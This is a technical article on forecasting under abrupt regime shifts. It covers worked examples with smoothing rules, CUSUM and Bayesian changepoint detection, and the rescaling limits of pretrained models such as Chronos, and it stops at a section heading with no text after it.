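# How forecasting models respond to abrupt regime shifts, and how to test it

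## What an abrupt regime shift is and what a forecaster can do about it

A regime shift is a sudden change in the process that generates a time series, such as when a tax permanently raises a price or a traffic jam halves the speed on a road. Forecasting methods extend past patterns into the future, so a shift tends to cause large errors until the method has taken in enough new data. Econometricians usually call this a structural break, while researchers who work on continuous data streams call it concept drift, a broader term that also covers slow change.

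A simple case is a series that stays near 0 for 100 steps, with a little random noise, and then moves to 10 and stays there. Steps 1 to 100 form one regime, a stretch of a series that a single unchanging process generates, and the steps from 101 onward form another. Step 101 is the change point, the first step of the new regime. This change is a level shift, a lasting move in the mean. Econometric papers also call it a location shift, which *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) defines as a move of the equilibrium mean to a new value. Real series may have several changes. In the standard set-up that *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews, m breaks at unknown dates divide a series into m + 1 regimes, and a break may change all of a model's coefficients or only some.

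The forecast origin is the last time step the forecaster has observed, and the horizon is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches. With an origin at step 98 and a horizon of 5, the forecast covers steps 99 to 103, so two of its targets are in the old regime and three are in the new one. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (Lin, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the origin as the first unobserved step, which is one step later. The context window is the set of past observations that a model receives as input. With a 50-step window and an origin at step 110, the model receives 40 values near 0 and 10 values near 10.

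### Changes that look alike at first

Several kinds of change can begin with the same value of 10 at step 101. *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) describes three of them using a factor between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of an event's effect that carries over from each step to the next. With a factor of 0, the series runs 10, 0, 0, a one-off spike. With a factor of 1, it runs 10, 10, 10, a level shift. Any factor in between gives a temporary change. At 0.7, the value Chen and Liu recommend for identifying temporary changes, the series runs 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and continues back towards 0.

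A change in variance makes values scatter more or less widely around the same mean. A change in dynamics alters how each value depends on the one before. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, study both with one simple process, in which each value equals the mean, plus a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance from the mean, plus fresh noise. Their usual fraction is 0.6, so a value 10 above the mean is followed on average by one 6 above it. With a fraction of 1, nothing pulls the series back towards the mean, so it wanders. Choi and his co-authors criticise recent work for often equating such persistence with an outright shift in the distribution.

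*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines the width of a change as the number of steps from its start to its completion. An abrupt change has a width of zero, while slower changes have a positive width and can be gradual or incremental. If a series moves from values near 0 to values near 10, a gradual drift mixes the two, with a growing share near 10. An incremental drift passes through the levels in between. Regimes can also return. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of when to refit models on streaming data, includes a simulated stream that switches between two regimes every 1,000 steps.

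### Anticipating, detecting and relearning

Anticipation means forecasting the jump before there is any sign of it, at step 100 or earlier. Detection means recognising from the first values near 10 that the series has changed, and relearning means working out what the new regime is like. A forecaster may do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

A forecaster usually cannot anticipate an abrupt shift from the series' own past. If two copies of a series are identical up to step 100, and then one jumps at step 101 while the other stays near 0, a forecaster that has only the first 100 values must issue the same forecast for both. *SynForecast* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial series, builds such pairs and checks that they match bit for bit before the break. The forecaster can widen its range of likely outcomes if jumps are common in similar series, but it has no grounds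 for picking step 101 over step 140. The exception is a series whose past changes follow a pattern, such as alternating between 0 and 10 every 100 steps, because its history contains information about the next switch.

Some charts wrongly suggest that a method anticipated a regime shift. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies a smoothing method to a simulated coefficient that drops abruptly from 0.45 to 0.10, and the smoothed line begins to fall before the drop. This early fall is an artefact of using data from both before and after each date. A fair test of anticipation gives the forecaster no data from after the forecast origin.

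Information from outside the series can help a forecaster predict a break. Castle and colleagues list six conditions for doing so. The break must be predictable in principle, relevant information must exist, and the forecaster must have it at the forecast origin. The model must embody that information, there must be a workable way to select the model, and the resulting forecasts must be accurate enough to use. They illustrate this with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Nobody had the information to predict the undersea earthquake that caused it. Once the wave was moving, warning devices like those already in the Pacific could have alerted distant coasts, but the Indian Ocean had none at the time. Readings from a sensor at sea are a leading variable for the water level on shore because they jump first. Castle and colleagues point out that the leading variable must itself shift, and unless it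 does so early enough to be useful, the forecaster has to predict that shift too.

When the date of an event is known, a forecaster can add an input series that marks it. The textbook chapter *Intervention Analysis Models and Outlier Detection* describes how to do this with either a pulse in a single time period or a step that switches on and stays on. The SAS software manual *Using Predictor Variables* gives a strike as an example of a single-period event and a tax rise as an example of a lasting one. The forecaster still has to estimate the size of the jump from earlier events of the same kind, judgement, or other series that went through a similar shock. *postshock* (2026), which describes a software package for forecasting after shocks, uses other series, which it calls donors.

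When the last value in a series is unusual, no calculation on the series alone can tell whether it is a spike, a temporary change or a level shift. Chen and Liu show that the estimated effect is the same under all three assumptions. A second value near 10 would be evidence against a spike, and one near 7 would suggest a temporary change, though noise may blur the difference for several steps. Waiting for more data makes the classification more reliable but delays it, and Cerqueira and colleagues consider this trade-off dependent on the application.

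An old remedy called intercept correction adds a recent forecast error to later forecasts without waiting to see whether the level has shifted or the value was a spike. If a model forecast 0 for step 101 and the actual value was 10, the correction would raise its forecast for step 102 from 0 to 10. The new forecast is right if the level has shifted and wrong by 10 if the value was a spike. *postshock* cites work by the econometricians Clements and Hendry in which such corrections reduced bias but sometimes made the errors more variable.

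How long relearning takes depends on how much has changed. Shaker and Hüllermeier observe in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams* that after an abrupt change, knowledge of the old regime may be obsolete and the learner may have to start from scratch. In the jump from 0 to 10, only the mean changes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a single new value estimates the new mean with a typical error of 1, and the average of four values has a typical error of 0.5. A new seasonal pattern in monthly data takes much longer to learn, because it takes a full year to observe every month once.

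### How a fixed forecaster can still adapt

A forecaster with fixed parameters can still change its forecast after the jump, because its inputs change. *FreshCast* (2026), which proposes a method for supplementing such frozen models, notes that new observations inside the context window enter the forecast directly, while anything outside the window affects it only through what the model encoded in training. The length of the window therefore matters a good deal. The *SynForecast* experiment tested a neural network with a window of 18 observations on series with and without an added level shift. Shifts inside the window strongly affected its accuracy, while shifts before the window had almost no effect.

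Many pretrained forecasting models, large networks trained on many series and then applied to new ones, also rescale their input. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM standardise the input values by mean and standard deviation, forecast in the standardised units and convert the result back. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) shows that if every value in the window and every target rises by the same amount, the forecast rises by that amount too, so the error stays the same however large the rise. The paper also tests both models zero-shot, without any training on the series at hand, on nine shifts in road traffic data. Accuracy held steady or improved in seven of the nine. Weekend traffic in one dataset raised the error by up to 29%, although it had the smallest measured shift in that dataset.

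The invariance holds only when the window and the targets have moved together, and just after a jump they have not. The window with 40 values at 0 and 10 at 10 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. After standardising, the network therefore receives a step from −0.5 to 2, and its forecast depends on how training shaped its response to steps.

Other forecasters carry an internal state, a set of numbers, such as a running average, that they revise with each observation by a fixed rule. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) compares two kinds of memory after an abrupt change. A sliding window of n steps drops the old regime completely after n steps. In an exponentially fading memory, the weight of the old regime shrinks by a constant factor at each step but never quite reaches zero. With a factor of 0.9, it takes between six and seven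 steps to halve. A state that reacts quickly to every surprise also reacts to noise. Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026) criticize earlier neural forecasters for this in *Black-Mamba* and propose one that revises its memory only when there is enough evidence of a lasting shift.

The remaining option is to re-estimate the parameters. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, distinguishes this from choosing a new form of model. The distinction matters after a shift because re-estimating the mean of a constant model will move it from 0 to 10, but no value of that mean can reproduce a seasonal cycle that has just begun. According to *SWIFT* (2026), updating a pretrained model's parameters during use also requires waiting for new observations, and repeated updates on noisy data can let errors build up.

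### Measuring the response

Reaction time is the number of observations, starting with the one at the change point, needed for the forecast to move a stated fraction of the way to the new regime. Suppose a series shifts from near 0 to near 10, and the forecast for the next step is 4 after one observation from the new regime, 7 after two and 9 after three. The reaction time is then two observations for half the distance and three for 90% of it.

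Recovery time is the number of observations, counted in the same way, before the expected error comes within a stated margin of a reference level and stays there. The definition uses the expected error, an average over many repetitions of the noise, because a single forecast can be right by luck. The error must stay within the margin because a forecast may pass through 10 on its way up to 14, in which case the forecaster has a short reaction time but a long recovery time.

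The result of a recovery test can depend on the choice of reference level. If the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 3 at the jump, even a perfect forecast of the new mean has an average squared error of 9, up from 1. A test that requires the error to return to its old level would then never register a recovery. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that average squared error cannot show whether the future became harder to predict or the forecasts became worse. They use an oracle baseline, a reference forecaster that is given information the tested model must infer, such as the change point or the true state of the generating process. Shaker and Hüllermeier instead train the same learner on the new regime from the start and take its performance as the level to regain.

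An off-distribution test uses data from a different distribution than the training data. Whether a jump within a series makes a test off-distribution therefore depends on what the model was trained on. The jump from 0 to 10 is off-distribution for a network trained only on quiet series, but it may be ordinary for one whose training data contained thousands of similar jumps.

Most published comparisons report one average error over a long test period, which implicitly treats the forecasting task as unchanging, as *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) notes. If a forecaster misses by 10 on the five steps after a change and by 1 on the other 995 steps of a test, its average error is 1.045. A forecaster that misses by 10 on 20 steps instead of five averages only 1.18. One that always misses by 1.2 ranks below both, even though its error doesn't rise after the change. Averages also hide these errors in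 real data. In traffic speed forecasts, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found errors of about 3 mph overall and up to 11 mph during transitions (*Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*).

The first cases are hand calculations on the jump from 0 to 10 and experiments on artificial data, where the experimenter sets the change point. Later cases cover road traffic, the economic shock of 2020, and a proposed benchmark score.

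## A quiet series that jumps, worked through simple forecasting rules

Without noise, the series stays at 0 for 100 steps and at 10 from step 101. The simplest rule forecasts that the next value will equal the last one. It forecasts 0 for step 101, which is wrong by 10, and then 10 for every later step, so it reacts after one observation, the shortest possible reaction time. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, observes that this rule tracks each jump perfectly but always one period late.

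A moving average of length m forecasts the mean of the last m values. After k observations from the new regime, k of those values are 10 and the rest are 0, so the forecast is 10k/m. The forecast rises linearly and reaches 10 after m observations.

Simple exponential smoothing moves each forecast by a fixed fraction of the error it has just made:

new forecast = old forecast + a × (latest value − old forecast)

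The fraction a is the smoothing weight. At a = 1 the rule is the last-value forecast, and at a = 0 the forecast never changes. Each new observation of 10 leaves a fraction 1 − a of the remaining error, so after k observations the forecast is wrong by 10(1 − a)ᵏ. With a = 0.2 the error starts 8, 6.4, 5.1 and first drops below 1 after eleven observations, going from 1.07 to 0.86. With a = 0.5 the error is 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.63, so it drops below 1 after four.

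### The price of speed

If the series had no noise, there would be no reason to forecast with anything but the last value. Suppose every value carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last-value forecast copies the latest noise in full, so its noise variance is also 1. Averaging the last m values cuts this to 1/m. Exponential smoothing puts weight a on the latest value, a(1 − a) on the one before, a(1 − a)² on the one before that, and so on. The forecast's variance is the data's variance times the sum of the squared weights, which is a/(2 − a), as the lecture notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive. Here, that gives a variance of 0.11 for a = 0.2 and 0.33 for a = 0.5.

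| Rule | Forecast after 1 new value | After 2 | After 4 | New values needed to come within 1 | Noise variance of forecast | Sum of errors from step 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Moving average, m = 3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 20 |
| Smoothing, a = 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 4 | 0.33 | 20 |
| Moving average, m = 9 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9 | 0.11 | 50 |
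| Smoothing, a = 0.2 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 11 | 0.11 | 50 |

Smoothing at 0.2 and the nine-step average have the same noise and the same total error after the jump, but smoothing corrects more of the error at first and takes longer to remove the rest. The total error equals the size of the jump times the average age of the data in the forecast. Nau gives this age as (m + 1)/2 for a moving average of m steps, and for smoothing it is 1/a, so both come to five steps here.

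Which weight is better depends on how often the series jumps. Each jump adds a total squared error of 278 at a = 0.2 and 133 at a = 0.5. The lower weight reduces the squared error from noise by 0.22 per step, so it needs 650 steps to make up the difference. If jumps between 0 and 10 come less than 650 steps apart, 0.5 is the better of the two weights. If they are rarer, 0.2 is better, even though its errors are much larger just after each jump.

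Nau compares the rules on a series of 99 values whose mean drifts up and down. The typical error (root mean square) is 122 for the last value, 104 for the three-term average, 102 for five terms, 104 for nine and 118 for nineteen. The last value and the nineteen-term average do worst. Averages of three to nine terms do about equally well, and Nau calls choosing among them on such small differences hairsplitting. After a sudden jump, however, the nine-term average takes three times as long as the three-term one to reach the new level.

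### Letting the weight change

In 1967 Trigg and Leach proposed a smoothing weight that rises when forecast errors stop looking like noise. Noise produces errors of both signs, which roughly cancel. After a level shift, a slow forecast misses in the same direction several times in a row. Their method keeps one running average of the errors with their signs and another of their absolute sizes. The absolute value of the first divided by the second becomes the new smoothing weight. It is near 0 when the errors cancel and near 1 when they all have the same sign.

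Suppose the running averages of the error and the absolute error both use a smoothing weight of 0.2, and stand at 0 and 0.8 before the jump. The error of 10 at step 101 raises them to 2 and 2.64. The forecast's smoothing weight is the ratio of the two, so it becomes 0.76, and the forecast rises to 7.6. After a second value of 10, the forecast reaches 9.5. This method therefore needs two observations to get above 9, while a fixed weight of 0.2 needs 11.

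If the 10 was a spike and the series goes back to 0, the adaptive forecast does badly. It again rises to 7.6, so the next error is −7.6. That error nearly cancels the signed average, and the weight falls to 0.02 just when the forecast needs to come down. The forecasts after the spike are 7.6, 7.4, 5.0, 2.6 and 1.2, compared with 2, 1.6, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 under fixed smoothing at 0.2. Quiet stretches also cause problems, because a few errors can have the same sign by chance. With independent errors and these settings, the ratio averages about a third, so the adaptive forecast is usually noisier than the fixed one it replaces.

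The evidence for such schemes was weak for a long time. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, recalls finding no credible evidence for any of them in a 1985 review. One later variant gave the best results reported on the series from one forecasting competition, but was the worst smoothing method tested on the series from another. Gardner makes an exception for Taylor's smooth transition method, which sets the weight using an S-shaped function of a variable such as the latest squared error. The user fits the function to past data, so the weight can rise after large errors if they have usually meant shifts in that series, or fall if they have usually meant spikes. On 1,428 monthly series, it had the lowest average percentage error of the methods Taylor tested, though its lead was less clear on other measures.

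### Spike or level shift

Nau reads the smoothing weight as the fraction of each error that is due to a change in level rather than a one-time event. A Bayesian calculation shows where such a fraction might come from. Suppose that in similar series, nine out of ten unusually large values were spikes and one was a level shift, and that either event adds exactly 10. A value of 10 at step 101 is then equally likely under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying the prior odds by it leaves them at 9 to 1 for a spike.

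The average forecast for step 102 is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as the forecast from smoothing with a weight of 0.1. It minimises the expected squared error, but the series is very unlikely to be near 1. It will be near 0 or near 10, so the forecast distribution should have a peak near each value.

The second value, y, has a mean of 0 after a spike and 10 after a shift. With a noise standard deviation of 1, it multiplies the odds of a shift by

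exp(−(y − 10)²/2) / exp(−y²/2) = exp(10y − 50)

At y = 5 this factor is 1 and the second value settles nothing. At y = 6 it is about 22,000, which turns odds of 9 to 1 for a spike into roughly 2,400 to 1 for a shift. (The calculation leaves out the possibility of two spikes in a row.)

Smaller jumps take longer to identify. If the two candidate levels are 0 and 2, a second value of exactly 2 multiplies the odds of a shift by only 7.4, which leaves a 55% probability that the jump was a passing disturbance. One more value of 2 raises the probability of a shift to 86%. In general, for a shift of d standard deviations, each observation from the new regime adds an average of d²/2 to the logarithm of the odds. This average, the information per observation, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. It is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation, 2 for a shift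 of two, and 50 for the jump from 0 to 10.

### How fast detection can be

A detector that raises an alarm at the slightest sign of change will be quick but often wrong. Statisticians therefore fix the average time between false alarms and ask how short the delay can be. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to the statistician Gary Lorden, he was the first to solve this problem for the worst case, in 1971. His measure of delay, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines it, takes the least favourable change point and the least favourable data before it. The limit is approximately

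delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

where log is the natural logarithm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the result to the output of language models, explains it as a budget. Rare false alarms require the detector to collect a certain amount of evidence before it stops, and each observation supplies a certain amount on average. For one false alarm per 1,000 steps the evidence needed is log 1,000, or 6.9. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 14 observations to detect, and a shift of two takes 3 to 4. For the jump from 0 to 10 the formula gives 0.14, which in practice means the first observation.

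Lorden also showed that Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum), a simple procedure from the 1950s, reaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. To detect an upward shift, CUSUM expresses each value as its distance from the old mean in standard deviations, subtracts a constant k, and adds the result to a running score. The score resets to 0 whenever it falls below 0, and an alarm is raised when it exceeds a threshold h. k is usually set to half the shift to be detected, so that the score tends to fall in the old regime and rise in the new one.

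The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies this method to 15 simulated values with a standard deviation of 5, whose mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth value. No single value crosses the usual limit of three standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the score is 0.1 at the seventh value, then rises to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 5.0 (just short of the threshold) and 5.9, which triggers the alarm on the fifth observation of the new regime. The chapter then estimates the new mean from the 11 values since the score was last 0 and gets 55.2. This is too low, partly because six of the 11 values came before the change.

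The limit formula becomes accurate as the time between false alarms grows without bound, but it is imprecise when delays are short. *XCHART Statement*, part of a SAS software manual, tabulates computed run lengths for CUSUM. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a one-sided chart gives a false alarm every 931 steps on average and detects a shift of one standard deviation in 10.4 observations, which is faster than the formula's supposed minimum of 13.7. For a shift of two standard deviations, with k = 1 and h = 2.5, the table gives 716 steps between false alarms and a delay of 3.25, against 3.3 from the formula. The formula is better at predicting how much the delay grows when h is raised. Raising h from 4 to 6 at k = 0.5 makes false alarms 7.6 times rarer, and for a shift of one standard deviation the formula predicts 4.1 more observations of delay, compared with 4.0 in the table.

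Accumulating evidence, as CUSUM does, helps most with small shifts. In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chart that uses only the newest value takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while CUSUM takes 10. At three standard deviations the single-value chart is faster, averaging 2.0 observations to CUSUM's 2.6, though it also gives somewhat more false alarms.

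### Averaging over possible change points

A forecaster can also work without an alarm. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) assign a probability to every possible run length, the number of observations since the last change point. Each run length gives a forecast based only on the data from that run. The overall forecast is the average of these forecasts, weighted by the posterior probability of each run length, which is a form of Bayesian model averaging.

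When a new value arrives, the method first computes how likely that value was under each run length. It then splits the probability of each run into two parts. One part goes to the run continuing, so the run length grows by one:

P(r + 1, data so far) = P(r, earlier data) × likelihood of the new value × (1 − H)

The other part goes to a change point, which sets the run length to zero:

P(0, data so far) = sum over all r of P(r, earlier data) × likelihood of the new value × H

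Dividing these numbers by their total turns them into probabilities. H is the hazard, the chance that a run ends at any given step. If regime lengths follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 250 steps, H is always 1/250, the setting Adams and MacKay use in two of their three examples. A run length of zero means the next observation will be the first of a new regime, so its forecast comes entirely from the prior, the distribution of levels the user considers plausible in advance.

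A jump to 10 is too large to show the recursion gradually updating, so this example uses a jump from 0 to 3, with noise of standard deviation 1. The hazard H is 1/250, the old mean is treated as known, and new levels have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. After one value of 3, the probability that a new regime has begun is 3%, because the hazard makes change points rare and noise occasionally reaches 3. The probability rises to 69% after a second 3 and 99% after a third. The forecasts after these three values are 0.1, 2.1 and 3.0, compared with 1.5, 2.3 and 2.6 from smoothing with a weight of 0.5. The Bayesian forecast barely moves at first, then moves almost all the way to the new level. It is also much less noisy than smoothing during the quiet stretch, because it averages over a long run, so it combines the stability and responsiveness that adaptive smoothing was designed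 to provide.

Unlike smoothing, Bayesian online changepoint detection requires the user to supply a hazard, a prior for new levels and a distribution for the noise. An error in the hazard does limited harm. Dividing it by ten raises the evidence needed by 2.3 units, which is about half an observation for a shift of three standard deviations. The noise distribution matters more. With normal noise, a value of 10 is so improbable under the old regime that the method immediately assigns nearly all its probability to a new one and forecasts 9.9 for the next step. If the value was a spike, that forecast is wrong by almost 10. The basic recursion has no hypothesis for a spike, so it cannot use the 9-to-1 experience used in the earlier calculation. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the method to data with outliers. Kirkendall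 had earlier proposed a smoothing system, described in Gardner's review, with separate models for steady periods, outliers and level shifts, each with its own posterior probability. Kirkendall tried it on two series but did not compare it with a benchmark.

Adams and MacKay also assume that the parameters of successive regimes are independent. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) places their recursion within a wider family of methods and labels it "prior reset" for this reason. A forecaster that resets to the prior discards everything it learned about the old regime, including a seasonal pattern that the jump may have left intact. If the series later returns to 0, the forecaster has to estimate that level again from the prior.

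In the original paper, Adams and MacKay apply the method to rock measurements from a well, daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and the dates of coal mine disasters. In the well data, the inferred change points match the visible jumps in the mean, and the forecast range widens right after each one, as it should when few relevant data remain. They plot these results but report no forecast errors and no comparison with simpler rules, so the examples show that the method finds plausible change points but not how much it improves forecast accuracy.

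### Sales that stop

Spare parts and other slow-moving goods often sell nothing for weeks at a time. For these goods, the level shift to worry about is a permanent drop to zero when a product becomes obsolete. Each new zero then looks just like the many before it.

Ordinary smoothing suits such series badly even without a shift. As Gardner explains, its forecast is too high just after a sale and too low just before the next one, which leads to excessive stock. The standard alternative, which Croston published in 1972, smooths the size of each sale and the interval between sales separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed interval to get the forecast per period. If a part sells 10 units every four weeks, the forecast is 2.5 a week. This method is biased upward, and later versions reduce the bias by multiplying the forecast by 1 − a/2. Eaves and Kingsman tested such a version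 on 11,203 repair parts of the Royal Air Force, and estimated that ordinary smoothing would require an extra £285 million of stock across the whole inventory.

Croston's method updates its averages of sale size and the interval between sales only when a sale occurs. If the part becomes obsolete, the forecast therefore stays at 2.5 a week forever, and its reaction time, in the sense used for the jump from 0 to 10, is infinite. The problem can go unnoticed when software handles thousands of items. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (2013) describes an inventory company that had to add its own rule, setting the forecast to 0 after two years without a sale.

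The Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method replaces the interval with the probability of a sale in any one period, and updates that probability every period, whether or not anything sells. Each period without a sale multiplies the probability by 1 − b, where b is a smoothing weight. After k such periods, the forecast has been multiplied by (1 − b)ᵏ, the same curve as for smoothing after a jump. With b = 0.1, the forecast of 2.5 falls to 0.87 after ten weeks without a sale and keeps falling towards zero without reaching it. *Intermittency and Obsolescence* (2014) proposes a variant that falls in a straight line and reaches zero.

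The decay can make the forecast too low for products that are still selling. If a part has a one-in-four chance of selling in any week, independently of the week before, the chance that the next ten weeks pass without a sale is 5.6%. The forecast will then have dropped by about two thirds even though demand hasn't changed, and the next sale only partly restores it, to about 1.8 if the size is again 10.

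Here CUSUM just counts the silent periods since the last sale, because a sale rules out obsolescence and resets the score to 0, while each silent period adds the same small amount of evidence. For a part that sells in one week out of four, waiting for 20 silent weeks in a row is enough to keep false alarms more than 1,000 weeks apart on average. A part that sells in one week out of twenty needs 77. The right waiting time depends heavily on the item, so a single cut-off does not suit a whole warehouse. If the same sales rates were monthly, a two-year rule would write off the first part by mistake about once in 4,000 months and the second about once in 48.

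## The same jump in large pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model has no equivalent of the weight in exponential smoothing, which the user can read and change. Its response to a jump depends on millions of parameters that stay fixed after training, and on the steps that turn the context window into a forecast. Some of those steps are simple enough to work out by hand.

Amazon's Chronos-2, a network with 120 million parameters, is a typical example. As Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chronos-2*, it first rescales the window, which can hold up to 8,192 values, then cuts it into patches of 16 consecutive values and converts each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. Attention layers update each vector with information from the others, using weights computed from the vectors' contents. The model then outputs 21 quantiles for every step of the horizon.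 A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. The 0.5 quantile is the median forecast, and about nine outcomes in ten should fall below the 0.9 quantile.

### A ceiling on the forecast

The first Chronos model, described in *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024), is designed like a language model, which predicts the next word from a fixed vocabulary. It divides each value by s, the mean absolute value of the window, and assigns the result to one of 4,094 equally spaced bins between −15 and 15, which serve as its vocabulary. To forecast, the model computes a probability for each bin, draws a bin according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats this until it has a complete path. Many such paths form the forecast distribution.

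No forecast can therefore exceed 15s. Suppose a full window of 512 values contains 511 values of 0.1 and then a single 100:

s = (511 × 0.1 + 100) / 512 = 0.295, so the highest possible forecast is 15 × 0.295 = 4.4

The last-value rule would already forecast 100, but Chronos cannot, however well its training prepared it for jumps, because 100 is above the highest value it can forecast. Each further observation of 100 replaces an old value in the window and raises this ceiling by 2.9. The ceiling is 31 after ten observations and passes 100 only after 34. It also applies to inputs, since the model assigns every value above it to the top bin.

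The delay is roughly the window length divided by 15. A window of 1,024 values would double it to 68 observations, and a window of 64 would cut it to five. The size of the jump hardly matters if the old level is tiny by comparison.

Most jumps do not reach the ceiling. A series that moves from 10 to 20 stays well below it, and a fall to zero is always within range. A jump from 0 to 10 just fits if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, because the noise alone makes s about 0.8 and the ceiling about 12. With a tenth of that noise, the model would need 31 observations after the jump before it could forecast 10. The problem mainly affects series that are close to zero before the jump, such as the sales of a product that suddenly becomes popular.

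Ansari and colleagues point out this limitation and test it on series that are zero except for a spike of height 1 every 10, 20 or 50 steps. The ceilings for these series are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.3, so the model can represent the spikes only in the first. They also describe the opposite problem, in which s is large compared with the movements that matter. For a series near 1,000, the bins are 7.3 apart, so a level shift of 3 may leave every value in the same bin. They suggest standardising such series before giving them to the model.

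### What newer models do instead

Most later models, including Chronos-2, TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt (Amazon's successor to the first Chronos) and Salesforce's Moirai, standardise the window by its mean and standard deviation. Toto, from the monitoring company Datadog, also standardises, but it scales each patch using only the data up to that point. These models convert numbers into vectors with a continuous function instead of sorting them into bins, so they have no top bin.

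Chronos-2 adds one more step, an inverse hyperbolic sine, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones much as a logarithm does. According to *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025), this reduces the influence of outliers. In the window with 511 values of 0.1 and one of 100, the 100 standardises to 22.6, which the extra step turns into 3.8, and the old values become −0.04. The model can express a forecast of 100 immediately by outputting 3.8, which the software converts back.

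The compression makes intermediate forecasts lower than they might appear. For example, an output halfway between −0.04 and 3.8 converts back to a forecast only 14% of the way from the old level to the new one.

Standardising creates a different problem when the window is nearly constant. If all the values are identical, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined, so the software has to substitute another number. If only the last value differs, it always standardises to the square root of one less than the window length, however large the jump. A sensor that reads 5.00 for 511 steps and then 5.01 therefore gives the network exactly the same input as a series that jumps from 0 to 1,000 after 511 steps. The network's response to both is the same apart from rescaling, even though the first jump may be a rounding error and the second a major event. Ordinary noise reduces this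 effect. With noise of standard deviation 1, a first value of 10 after the jump standardises to about 9, compared with 22.6 without noise.

A large jump can also hide smaller patterns. Suppose a series has a daily cycle that swings by 1 in each direction, and its level jumps by 100. Once half the window comes from the new regime, the standard deviation is about 50, and dividing by it shrinks the cycle's swing to about 0.02. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested several models on series that mix large and small patterns. Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai forecast the small pattern less well as the difference in scale grew, while the original Chronos reproduced it well. A model may therefore find the new level quickly but lose the daily cycle until the old regime has left the window, which takes 341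 days for a full Chronos-2 window of hourly data.

The user can shorten the window, but that also removes useful history. In tests of the first Chronos, average accuracy improved as the window grew to about 1,024 values, then levelled off or fell. Developers who choose a window by average accuracy will therefore tend to choose a long one, even if a shorter window would work better just after a jump.

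### Patches and attention

Chronos-2 reads its input in patches of 16 observations, but it can use each new observation as soon as it arrives. When the window does not divide evenly into patches, the model pads the oldest end, so the last patch always ends at the forecast origin. After one observation from the new regime, that patch holds 15 old values and one new one. After 16, it holds only values from the new regime.

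Until then, a single vector represents both old and new values. If the old values are 0 and the new ones 10, the patch's average accounts for a sixteenth of its sum of squares after one new observation, half after eight and all after 16. The rest is rapid variation within the patch. This matters because Yu and colleagues found that models with large patches learn slow variation better than fast variation. They tested two versions of Chronos-Bolt on a series that combined a slow wave and a fast one. The version with patches of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, while the version with patches of a single value captured it better. In the version with larger patches, attention went mostly to the patches dominated by slow variation.

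Their experiment with outliers shows why a developer might still want large patches. They added random outliers to a smooth wave and repeated the test 30 times. Patches of one value gave better forecasts when there were no outliers, but patches of 16 did better when there were many, because they smoothed the outliers away. The first value after a level shift looks like an outlier, so the same smoothing probably slows the reaction to a real shift, although Yu and his co-authors did not test one.

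Attention can help or hinder a model's response to a jump. A window of 512 values has 32 patches, and during the first 16 steps after the jump only the last patch contains any of the new regime. That patch would contribute about 3% of the total if attention weighted all patches equally, but trained networks weight them unequally. In the first Chronos, each value attended mostly to its close neighbours, while Chronos-Bolt spread its attention more evenly. Large input values also produce large vectors in Chronos-Bolt, and these can dominate the rest of the window. This should help the model detect a jump, but it also made the forecasts steadily worse as outliers grew.

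The concentrated attention of the first Chronos makes it good at copying. It finds an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values and repeats what came next. This works well when an earlier regime returns, but the stretch it copies can be out of date. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a wave grows and then shrinks. Chronos matched the latest values to a stretch from the growing phase and forecast further growth, while Chronos-Bolt correctly forecast a decline.

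How a network responds to a half-filled patch also depends on what followed similar patches in its training data, including any artificial jumps the developers added.

### Mean, median or two peaks

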